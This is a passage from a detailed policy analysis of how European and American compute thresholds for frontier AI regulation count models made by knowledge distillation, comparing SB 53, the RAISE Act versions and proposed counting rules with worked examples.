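The provider of a model above the threshold can, in principle, also escape the duties by showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced, so the difference in treatment is smaller than it looks from the threshold alone. But that provider has to supply the evidence and carry out its duties while the Commission considers it. If a student model is below the threshold, the Commission has to find it and justify designating it.

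Timing also favours the student's developer. A provider that doesn't notify the Commission when its model passes the threshold still has the duties from that moment, and risks a fine. If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties begin only when it informs the provider. The developer of a student below the threshold could therefore publish its weights before any designation, and the Commission could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

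The scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 90*. The Commission had appointed the panel's 60 members by early June 2026, ten months after the duties took effect. Their work includes classifying models, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission may lack capacity, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size cannot test every capable student model, so it will depend on outsiders to point out the important ones.

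### Enforcement and revision

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties.

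Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on general-purpose models. A whistleblower could report a student model that is more capable than its compute count would indicate. No public reports of a model below the threshold being designated had been found by early December 2026, though an unreported designation is possible.

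The counting rules seem not to have changed. In spring 2026, the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies.

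The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, the Commission had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

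Raising the threshold without changing what counts would leave more distilled models outside the presumption. In the worked example, even the student whose teacher scored all its training text would fall well below a threshold of 10^26, whether or not the scoring counts. The Commission would then rely more on designation to cover capable students, while giving low priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

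## What American laws count

American lawmakers give far fewer instructions for counting compute than the European Commission does. The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, now revoked, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order gave no counting method and didn't mention distillation. It also described the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, and many student models are smaller.

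The Commerce Department used the same figure in its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. With both federal measures gone, developers are left with state laws, starting with California's.

### California's definition

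California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's compute count as cumulative, but it is narrower than the European one because the definition doesn't mention generating synthetic data, as the European recital does. The word "include" may leave room for other computation, but every example in the definition changes the weights of the model in question, which training a separate teacher doesn't do. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), which compares California's law with New York's, also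 notes that California's definition lacks the concept of knowledge distillation.

The table applies the definition to the earlier worked example, in which training the teacher took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The statute gives no such examples, so these counts are interpretations.

| How the developer makes the student | Likely count in California | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prunes the teacher and retrains what remains | over 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
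| Starts from random weights, with the teacher scoring all 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24, or 1.5 × 10^25 if scoring counts | No |
| Starts from random weights, pre-trains on ordinary text and fine-tunes on 10 billion tokens from the teacher | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |

Because the pruned student keeps some of the teacher's weights, it is most naturally read as a material modification of the teacher, so the teacher's original training run counts.

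Whether the teacher's scoring counts is harder to settle. If the teacher scores the text while the student trains, a regulator could treat the scoring as part of the student's training run. The argument is weaker if the developer stored the scores months earlier. Counting the scoring can put this student over the European threshold, but it makes no difference in California, because the total with scoring is 1.5 × 10^25, less than a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. The teacher would need about 3.2 trillion active parameters, eight times as many as in the example, for its scoring to put this student over the American threshold.

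The definition is more likely to matter for large models that a developer merges from specialists. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^25 operations. The developer trains three copies of it with reinforcement learning, each in a different subject and each for 10^25 operations, and then distils all three into another copy for 10^24. The final model's own training adds up to 8.1 × 10^25 operations, or 1.1 × 10^26 with the specialists' training included. The statute counts reinforcement learning that the developer applies to a preceding model, but here the developer applied it to three siblings of the final model. On a narrow reading, the company therefore has no frontier model. If it had trained one model on all three subjects, all of the reinforcement learning would have counted.

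When a student starts from another company's weights, the original training run seems to count toward the student's total no matter who paid for it, so a company that prunes someone else's frontier model may end up with a frontier model of its own. But the company would probably not be a frontier developer, because that definition also depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If that reading is right, nobody has duties for the pruned student. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside New York's nearly identical definition. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

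SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour counting only the student's own training compute over adding compute from a teacher that may belong to someone else.

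### When a developer sells only the student

In California, as in New York, a company that trains a teacher above the threshold becomes a frontier developer even if it sells only a student. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a company qualifies once it has begun training a frontier model.

The company's duties, though, concern only its frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so New York's amended text is a guide to both. If the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework that covers the security of the teacher's unreleased weights and the risks of using the teacher internally. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks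 every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. It must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, available to others, and a student trained from random weights is probably neither.

The internal assessments probably do not cover dangerous abilities that a student acquires from its teacher, even though generating the student's training data is an internal use of the teacher. The definition of catastrophic risk requires an incident in which a frontier model itself gives expert help with a weapon, commits certain crimes without human oversight or evades control. If a student below the threshold helped someone make a biological weapon, the incident would not seem to qualify, and the developer would have no duty under these laws to report it.

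A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has even fewer duties. If it never releases the teacher, it mainly has to report serious incidents involving the teacher and avoid false statements about the teacher's risks. Under the New York State Assembly's copy of the state's amended law, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

New York's law also has a territorial limit that helps a company with an unreleased teacher. It covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company trains and runs its teacher in Texas and sells only the student to New Yorkers, the law apparently gives it no duties, because the teacher stays outside New York and the student is not a frontier model. California's law has no such limit, although Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't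 apply outside the state.

### New York's clause on distilled models

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, would have treated many of these students differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A student produced by knowledge distillation from such a model also qualified if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

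The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, "or the output of a larger artificial intelligence model", to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers a student that matches the teacher's logits as well as one that trains on teacher-written text, so a company could not have avoided the clause by switching from one method to the other. The definition has several gaps, however:

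- On-policy distillation may not count as supervised learning, because the student learns from scores on its own attempts.
- The teacher has to be larger than the student, which excludes specialists merged into a model of the same size. The Act doesn't specify whether size means total or active parameters.
- The student must have "similar or equivalent" capabilities, but the Act names no test for this. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came much closer to its teacher in maths than in science, and lawyers could argue either way about such a model.
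- The teacher must have qualified through its own compute and cost. A student of a student would therefore escape, unless its developer had also distilled the original teacher.

Developers can estimate a compute count in advance, but they also have to train and test a student before they can know whether its capabilities are similar enough to its teacher's to meet the requirement.

The cost tests would have excluded many students too. The Act measured cost at average published cloud prices and counted only a model's final training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. At that rate, training the 30-billion-parameter student in the worked example costs about $1.9 million, well below the $5 million threshold. Training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs about $84 million, so even the teacher would not have been a frontier model. Published cloud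 prices may be higher than this estimate. Prices 20% higher would have brought in the teacher, but only prices more than 2.6 times as high could have brought in the student.

The result could also have depended on when the teacher scored the text. If it did so during the student's final run and its forward passes counted as part of that run, the student's cost would rise to about $10 million, twice the minimum. A developer who computed the scores beforehand could argue that the scoring belonged to an earlier stage.

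Students that learn from a teacher only after pre-training fit the clause even less well. If the final training run means fine-tuning, training the student on 10 billion tokens of teacher-written text costs about $1,300 at the same price. If it means the large pre-training run, the cost is $1.9 million, still below the minimum. The clause would mainly have covered expensive students, although cheap fine-tuning can also bring large gains, as the experiments show.

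The New York State Senate's first version of the bill, from March 2025, was broader. It treated every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little the student cost, and it did not limit compute cost to the final run. The table compares the three versions.

| | First print, March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student below 10^26 operations | Frontier model if its teacher was one | Frontier model if it also cost over $5 million | Not a frontier model |
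| Compute cost | All training | Final training run | No cost test |
| Who has duties | Developers with over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models, including one model costing over $5 million | Developers with over $100 million in total compute costs for frontier models | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |

The December version would have closed the gaps described above for a student that met its conditions. The student would have been a frontier model, so selling it in New York would have brought it under the Act wherever the company kept the teacher. Before release, a large developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol for the student, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. The developer could not have released the student if doing so would have created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act defined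 critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon or crime.

### The burden on start-ups

Critics argued that the clause would burden small companies. Eden's *New York’s RAISE Act*, an assessment for the law firm BurgherGray, called it a "knowledge distillation trap". He thought a start-up with $30 million in capital that spent $5 million on distillation would have to write safety protocols, review them every year, keep records for five years and report incidents, and that a $1 million fine could threaten its existence. *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, a campaign page from the AI Alliance, a group of more than 190 organisations, claimed that the bill would regulate any developer that spent over $5 million on a model distilled from a frontier model.

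The signed text doesn't support this. Its duties applied only to large developers, those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Eden's start-up would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, and would have had to train about 20 students at that price to become one. A company that had trained a qualifying teacher would already have passed the $100 million test, so the clause would mostly have affected the teacher's own developer and other companies that spent heavily on frontier models.

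This protected start-ups but left a gap in the clause. A small company that distilled a competitor's frontier model for $6 million and published the weights would have had no duties, even though its student model would have met the Act's definition of a frontier model.

The AI Alliance also objected that a company which published a teacher's weights would have to anticipate the risks of smaller models that others distilled from it. This objection has more support in the Act's text. The required safety protocol had to describe testing for whether a frontier model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The teacher's developer therefore had to do part of the work of assessing this risk. The developer knows the teacher best but may not know who is distilling it. The Alliance overstated the duty when it called such forecasting impossible,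 because the Act required a detailed testing procedure and reasonable precautions, not a prediction of every later use.

The Consumer Technology Association made a related argument about start-ups in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), though it did not mention distillation. It feared that the risk of enforcement would discourage companies from publishing open models, which many start-ups build their products on. This could hurt even start-ups that have no legal duties of their own.

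### Why New York removed the clause

Hochul signed the December version on the condition that the legislature would amend it. Her memorandum, as quoted by DWT, objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's, and City & State New York (2025) also described her proposal as a complete rewrite. She and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, then settled on a compromise that used much of the Californian text but kept several of New York's provisions.

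The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. The new definition of a frontier model matches California's almost word for word. It has no clause on distillation and does not define the term. The amendment also removed the duty to test whether a model could be used to create another model.

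The stated aim of the wider change was to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The National Law Review, which quoted this aim, still expected the distillation clause to survive. A shared definition makes compliance easier because a company can make one calculation for both states.

None of this explains why the clause on distillation in particular was removed. The ten legislative findings at the start of the amending bill don't mention it, and neither do the passages of Hochul's memorandum that DWT quotes in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The closest passage is about incident reports on a model that an unrelated company has modified. In these reports, the original developer may explain the limits of its knowledge. Cooley and MultiState both note the clause's removal, but neither gives a reason for it.

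The clause was most likely dropped because New York copied a definition that had never contained one. The negotiators did not necessarily overlook it, since they kept New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and added a requirement for large developers to file ownership details with the state. They could presumably have kept a clause on distilled models too if either side had made it a priority. MultiState considers that both versions of the law cover the most advanced developers. That is a fair description of the companies, but the amended version no longer covers most of their distilled models.

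The clause may briefly have been in force. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March 2026, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days after that date. The amended Act starts on 1 January 2027, so the clause never had any practical effect.

New York could recover a little of what it gave up through a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules, including additional reporting requirements. From 2028, the office's annual report must also include any changes to the law it recommends. The office might require frontier developers to disclose which students they have made from their frontier models. It probably couldn't extend the statute's definition to those students, and it would have no authority over a company whose only model is a student below 10^26 operations.

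### Federal proposals

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, would bring nearly the same definition of a frontier model as California's into national law. It also counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modifications, and it does not mention distillation. A student trained from random weights would be in the same position as in California.

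The bill is a little less clear about pruned students. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Pruning changes the model itself rather than how it is deployed, but a regulator could still describe the retraining that follows as fine-tuning and count the original run on that basis.

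The proposed rule for updating the threshold would make it harder to cover student models later. A Commerce Department official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account, but could only raise it. The bill directs the official to choose the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that don't. If distillation allowed developers to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, that goal would call for a lower threshold, which the official could not set.

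Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), deals mainly with distillation. Four senators introduced it in August. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by extracting what they can from American models. Passing it would not change the compute count of an American company that distils its own teacher model, because that company is not a foreign adversary.

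## Ways to count the teacher

The European and American laws mostly leave the teacher's training out of the student's count. Other rules would give very different totals for the same model. In the earlier worked example, a teacher with 400 billion parameters scores all 15 trillion tokens used to train a student with 30 billion parameters. Training the student takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, the teacher's forward passes take 1.2 × 10^25, and training the teacher takes 1.2 × 10^26. The table applies six rules to this student and to a variant where the teacher only writes 10 billion tokens for fine-tuning.

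| Rule | Teacher scores all pre-training text | Teacher writes 10 billion tokens for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Student's training plus teacher's forward passes | 1.47 × 10^25 | 2.71 × 10^24 |
| The same plus all of the teacher's training | 1.35 × 10^26 | 1.23 × 10^26 |
| The same, with the teacher's training split among ten students | 2.67 × 10^25 | 1.47 × 10^25 |
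| The larger of the teacher's and the student's training | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Derivation: any student of a covered teacher that costs over $5 million | Covered only if the cost includes forward passes | Not covered |

The highest total is 50 times the lowest. The student whose teacher scored all its text falls below the European threshold of 10^25 only if the count leaves out the teacher entirely. It exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 only if the count includes all of the teacher's training or uses the larger of the two models' figures.

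Each rule that adds operations together corresponds to a different set of weights in the formula by Busbridge and colleagues. For example, a rule that splits the teacher's training equally among ten students gives the teacher's forward passes a weight of 1 and its training a weight of 0.1.

### Student's training only

The industry's own guidance comes close to this rule. The 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, doesn't mention distillation. It treats separately trained models as one model only if a developer combines them and then trains the combination further, so the natural reading is that a teacher and its student each have their own count. Epoch AI's published estimates similarly add pre-training to post-training compute and leave out other uses, such as generating synthetic data.

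The rule is easy to apply, but a student model's compute count is the same whether it trained on a frontier model's outputs or only on ordinary text.

The Forum's reasoning also fits distillation poorly. The Forum would leave out experimental branches that a developer discards, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". But the purpose of distillation is to transfer information from the teacher to the student, so by the same argument there is more reason to count the teacher's compute than a discarded branch's.

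### Adding the teacher's forward passes

Researchers who report the compute used in distillation often count the teacher's forward passes but not its training. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) does this. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small models that work out which person or place a text refers to, does the same. It also counts the compute used when a model generates text during training. This convention suits a researcher who already has a teacher and wants to know how much compute an experiment took.

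Erben and colleagues proposed a legal version in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. For unclear cases, they give a test with two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for that model which depend on the model's current state?

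If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts. For a frozen teacher, one that no longer changes, they would count the forward passes that produce soft labels (the teacher's probabilities) but not the teacher's training. They would also leave out text a teacher writes, because a developer can store it and train other models on it, much like a dataset written by people. They acknowledge that this conflicts with recital 111 of the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines count such text when it is private.

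The test doesn't fully support the study's treatment of soft labels. When a frozen teacher scores a fixed text, the scores don't depend on the student's state, and any student with the same vocabulary can reuse them. A strict reading of the test would exclude these forward passes and return the example student's compute count to 2.7 × 10^24. On-policy distillation passes the test easily, because the teacher scores text the student has just written. Erben and colleagues list how to attribute compute in distillation among the problems that still need work.

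Under the researchers' proposal, developers would also not have to track in detail operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked. The 20% figure is based on measurement error. Estimates based on chip use and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the discrepancy to about 18%, which the researchers rounded up to 20%.

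In the main example, the teacher's forward passes make up 82% of the combined compute, so the developer would have to track them. Even in the extreme case of phi-4, generating the synthetic data took only about a fifth of the combined compute, which is right at the limit.

For the student that trains on 10 billion teacher-written tokens, the teacher's forward passes add at most 3% to the count, even when discarded samples are included. The Frontier Model Forum would accept any approximation that changes a total by less than 5%, so a developer following its guidance could leave these passes out even if the rule included them.

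Yet a small amount of teacher-generated text can greatly change a model. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2% as much compute as the original training.

A rule based on forward passes would therefore give developers a reason to replace pre-training text scored by the teacher with a small set of examples written by it. The rule would also favour mixture-of-experts teachers, since only active parameters are used in the calculation. If the teacher in the example had 400 billion parameters but activated only 20 billion for each token, scoring the whole text would take 6 × 10^23 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^25. The student's total would then be 3.3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold, even if this teacher were just as capable.

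### Adding all of the teacher's training

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for strict legal limits on the most powerful AI, supports the fullest count. A distilled model's total would include the compute used to train both the student and the larger model that supplied "synthetic data or other training input". Casper and colleagues, in the compute accounting paper mentioned earlier, would count a whole project's compute.

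These two proposals can differ in whether they include the teacher. If a company trains a teacher in order to distil it, the teacher clearly belongs to the student's project. If the company trained the teacher two years earlier as a commercial product, whether it belongs depends on how the law defines a project. The rule in *Keep the Future Human* would include the teacher in both cases.

A full count is hard to escape by changing methods. Both students in the table are above the American threshold, although one teacher ran 1,500 times as many operations as the other. This matters especially for the policy *Keep the Future Human* describes, in which the US government would ask companies not to start training runs above 10^27 operations. Such a limit would achieve little if a company could divide the work between a teacher and a student and count each separately. Gaps matter less for a threshold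 that leads to evaluations and reports.

But a full count doesn't depend on how much the student learned. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples would be assigned all of Gemini's training compute, and so would a 100-million-parameter model trained on a single paragraph from Gemini. The rule needs a minimum amount of teaching or spending to exclude such cases, but developers can try to stay below that minimum. The student's developer also may not know the teacher's training compute, because many companies don't disclose it.

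### Splitting the teacher among its students

A regulator could divide a teacher's training compute among its students, as an accountant would divide the cost of a machine among the products it makes. With ten students, each student's count would include 1.2 × 10^25 operations from the teacher's training. This calculation is sensible for a company deciding whether a teacher is worth its cost.

If a law divided a teacher's compute equally among its students, a student's count would, oddly, fall whenever the teacher gained another student. In the main example, the count is 1.35 × 10^26 with one student. Adding a second reduces it to 7.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold, though the first student's abilities haven't changed.

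The student fine-tuned on teacher-written text could drop below the European threshold if there were enough students. Its count would be 1.02 × 10^25 with 16 students and 9.8 × 10^24 with 17. A developer could make the extra students by fine-tuning more copies of the same pre-trained model, which takes 1.8 × 10^21 operations per copy. If each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, each copy would cost about $2,500.

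A regulator could refuse to count near-identical copies, but would then have to decide how different two students must be to count separately. It would also have to choose a date for the count, since a company may release its first student a year before its tenth. If the teacher also serves paying customers, the company could argue that some of the teacher's compute should be assigned to them too.

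### Taking the larger of the two

A regulator could count the larger of the two models' training compute instead of the sum. Erben and colleagues recommend something similar for a model built from parts of existing models. In their example, ten models of 10^25 operations each are combined into a mixture of experts. They say the combination should count as 10^25, the compute of its most compute-intensive part, rather than 10^26, because it mainly uses abilities its parts already have.

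They don't propose this for distillation, but the argument applies to it quite well. A student usually stays below its teacher's level, so the teacher's compute is a rough upper limit on the compute that the student's ability represents. Adding the student's training compute would suggest that the student is more capable than its teacher. The difference is small in the main example, at 1.2 × 10^26 without the student's training and 1.35 × 10^26 with it.

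The rule works less well when a student exceeds its teachers. In the earlier case of three specialists distilled into one general model, each specialist has a count of 9 × 10^25 operations and the final model's own training has a count of 8.1 × 10^25. The larger figure is below the American threshold, but the total for all the operations is 1.11 × 10^26, which is above it. Erben and colleagues recognise that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence of this, and suggest that regulators return to adding up all the compute if it happens.

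Like a full count, this rule also covers a very weak student if its teacher is large enough.

### Covering students of a covered teacher

A derivation rule covers a student because its teacher is above the threshold, without calculating a combined total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend this as one of two remedies. They would apply the duties to every model distilled from such a teacher, regardless of the student's compute or whether the company ever released the teacher. The clause that New York deleted worked on the same principle but added a floor of $5 million.

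With a floor, the outcome depends on what counts as cost. Erben and colleagues report that training typically achieves 20% to 60% of a chip's peak speed. At 40%, an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. If an hour costs $2, then

student's training: (2.7 × 10^24) / (1.44 × 10^18) × $2 ≈ $3.8 million

with forward passes: (1.47 × 10^25) / (1.44 × 10^18) × $2 ≈ $20 million

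The student costs less than a $5 million floor without the teacher's forward passes and far more with them. Heim and Koessler's lower price halves both costs, but the first is still below the floor and the second still above it. At the prices used here, even a teacher no larger than the student would bring the cost to at least $5 million if it scored all the training text. The student that learns from 10 billion teacher-written tokens costs about $3.8 million with or without the teacher's forward passes, or $3.9 million if discarded samples are also counted.

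The floor also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. At 20% of peak speed, training the student would cost $7.5 million even without the forward passes. Training the same student could therefore trigger duties for a less efficient company but not for a more efficient one.

Falling prices would weaken the floor over time. Erben and colleagues note that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At the prices above, five million dollars buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If prices kept falling at that rate, the same sum would buy 10^25 after about three and a half years. A student whose own training reached the floor would then already be above the European threshold, so the derivation rule would add nothing for it. A floor stated in operations would avoid this problem and disputes over prices.

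Neither kind of floor deals with changes that use little compute but have large effects, and the Commission's one-third test for modified models has the same weakness. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, repeat an objection by Hacker and Holweg that the test may miss methods such as knowledge editing, which uses negligible compute to change particular facts stored in a model. The test may miss fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions for the same reason.

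Floors can also be very high. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. That compute floor is 11 times the compute used in all of the student's training in the example.

A derivation rule without a floor would cover both students in the table. It would still miss a student whose teacher is just below the threshold, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose a second remedy.

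### A lower threshold for reused models

Their second remedy is to lower the threshold for any model made by distillation or a similar method, by the same factor as the method reduces training compute. Assuming a reduction of up to tenfold, the European threshold for such models would be 10^24 and the American one 10^25. Both students in the table would then exceed the European threshold on their own training alone. The American threshold could cover only the student whose teacher scored all its text, and only if the teacher's forward passes counted.

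This remedy requires knowing only that there was a teacher. It would also cover the developer in the earlier example who trains a teacher with 8 × 10^24 operations and a student with 6 × 10^24. However, it applies the same factor to every kind of distillation, so a student that trained on a few hundred examples would face the same lower threshold as one that learned from a teacher throughout pre-training.

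Pistillo and Villalobos, however, would count fine-tuning toward the American threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because a smaller amount rarely adds general capabilities. They derive the figure from published scaling laws, under which a model needs about 14.4% more compute to reduce its loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. Fine-tuning on the teacher's 10 billion tokens takes less than 0.1% of the student's pre-training compute. That compute would not count toward the threshold, but the fine-tuning could make the student a distilled model with a lower threshold. A law that adopted both recommendations would have to specify which one applies to training on teacher-written text.

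*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also sets a lower limit for existing models. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, but for models that predate the agreement, it would ban further training that uses more than 10^23. Many of those models would already have been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and people could still download the open ones. The drafters considered it impractical to stop people from using these models but feasible to prevent large modifications. Their lower limit applies to the added compute, whereas Pistillo and Villalobos would apply theirs to the new model's total compute.

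### Double counting

If the counts for a teacher and its ten students all include the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 training operations, the eleven counts together contain about 1.3 × 10^27 operations of teacher training, although the company performed only 1.2 × 10^26. This repetition does not matter for a threshold, which applies to each model separately, but it would be a serious error in an estimate of a country's electricity use. European law already accepts such repetition for models that start from existing weights. If ten companies each prune the same open model, the count for each pruned model includes the original training.

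Counting the same operations twice within one model is a mistake. In the example with three specialists, each specialist includes the base model's 8 × 10^25 operations, and so does the model distilled from them. Adding the four models' full totals gives 3.5 × 10^26, more than three times the 1.11 × 10^26 operations actually performed. When a developer merges models' weights, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the compute specific to each specialist. The same method works for distilled specialists, as long as the developer records which models share a base.

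### Chains of teachers

*Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) lists several practices in which a distilled model helps to train another. Developers may distil a model into successive generations of itself, compress it in stages, or use a medium-sized "teacher assistant" between a large teacher and a small student. If every model's count includes its teacher's full count, the totals grow with each generation even when the models don't improve.

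A law could stop at the direct teacher, but a developer could then put another model in between. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter teacher trains an assistant with 30 billion parameters, and the assistant then scores the same 15 trillion tokens for a final student of equal size. If only the assistant's own training run counts for the assistant, the final student's total is

2.7 × 10^24 + 9 × 10^23 + 2.7 × 10^24 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

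for its own training, the assistant's forward passes and the assistant's training. A count that was supposed to include the teacher in full would put this student below the European threshold. The developer would have to pay for an extra training run, and the student might lose some ability along the way.

Taking the larger figure handles chains better. The highest count in this chain is 1.2 × 10^26, however many assistants the developer adds. This method also works better when a student has many teachers at once. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose makers used 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. Adding up all 17 training runs would give a model trained on this dataset an enormous total, while taking the largest single run would give a more believable figure. But this method still requires knowing, at least roughly, how much compute the largest teacher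 used.

A model's covered status never expires under the larger-figure rule or a derivation rule that follows the whole chain. A student could remain covered because of a distant ancestor that ordinary models had already overtaken. Lawmakers could limit this by raising the threshold over time or by requiring each student in the chain to exceed a floor. They could also end the chain after a fixed number of generations, which would be arbitrary but easy to apply.

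### Text that models have already written

Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, and developers train on it whether they want to or not. If any amount of teacher-written text counted, every new model might inherit compute from several frontier models. Erben and colleagues leave out all synthetic text, partly because it is difficult to check whether a dataset contains any and harder still to tell which model wrote it.

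A narrower rule could cover only deliberate teaching, in which a developer generates outputs, orders them from someone else or selects a dataset because a particular model wrote it. Developers know when they do this and would usually have records of it. Ordinary web pages that happen to contain a chatbot's answers would not count. The Commission's exclusion for public data differs because it also applies when a developer deliberately trains on a published set of a frontier model's solutions.

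The narrower rule, which covers only deliberate use of a teacher's outputs, would still treat similar models differently. A base model may have learned to reason from model-written solutions scattered across the web, while a competitor's model learned the same thing from a dataset its developer ordered. Erben and colleagues warn against another such distinction, between companies that generate synthetic data themselves and companies that acquire it elsewhere. The rule can treat those two companies alike, but it would not count accidental teaching.

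### Small developers

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their remedies would be manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 had trained models above 10^24. But they warn that distillation is cheap and the number of such organisations could rise considerably. They cite Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that a team of six trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

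Their figures are now old. According to the draft treaty, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the forecast is right, a regulator will have many more models to supervise even before it adds any student models.

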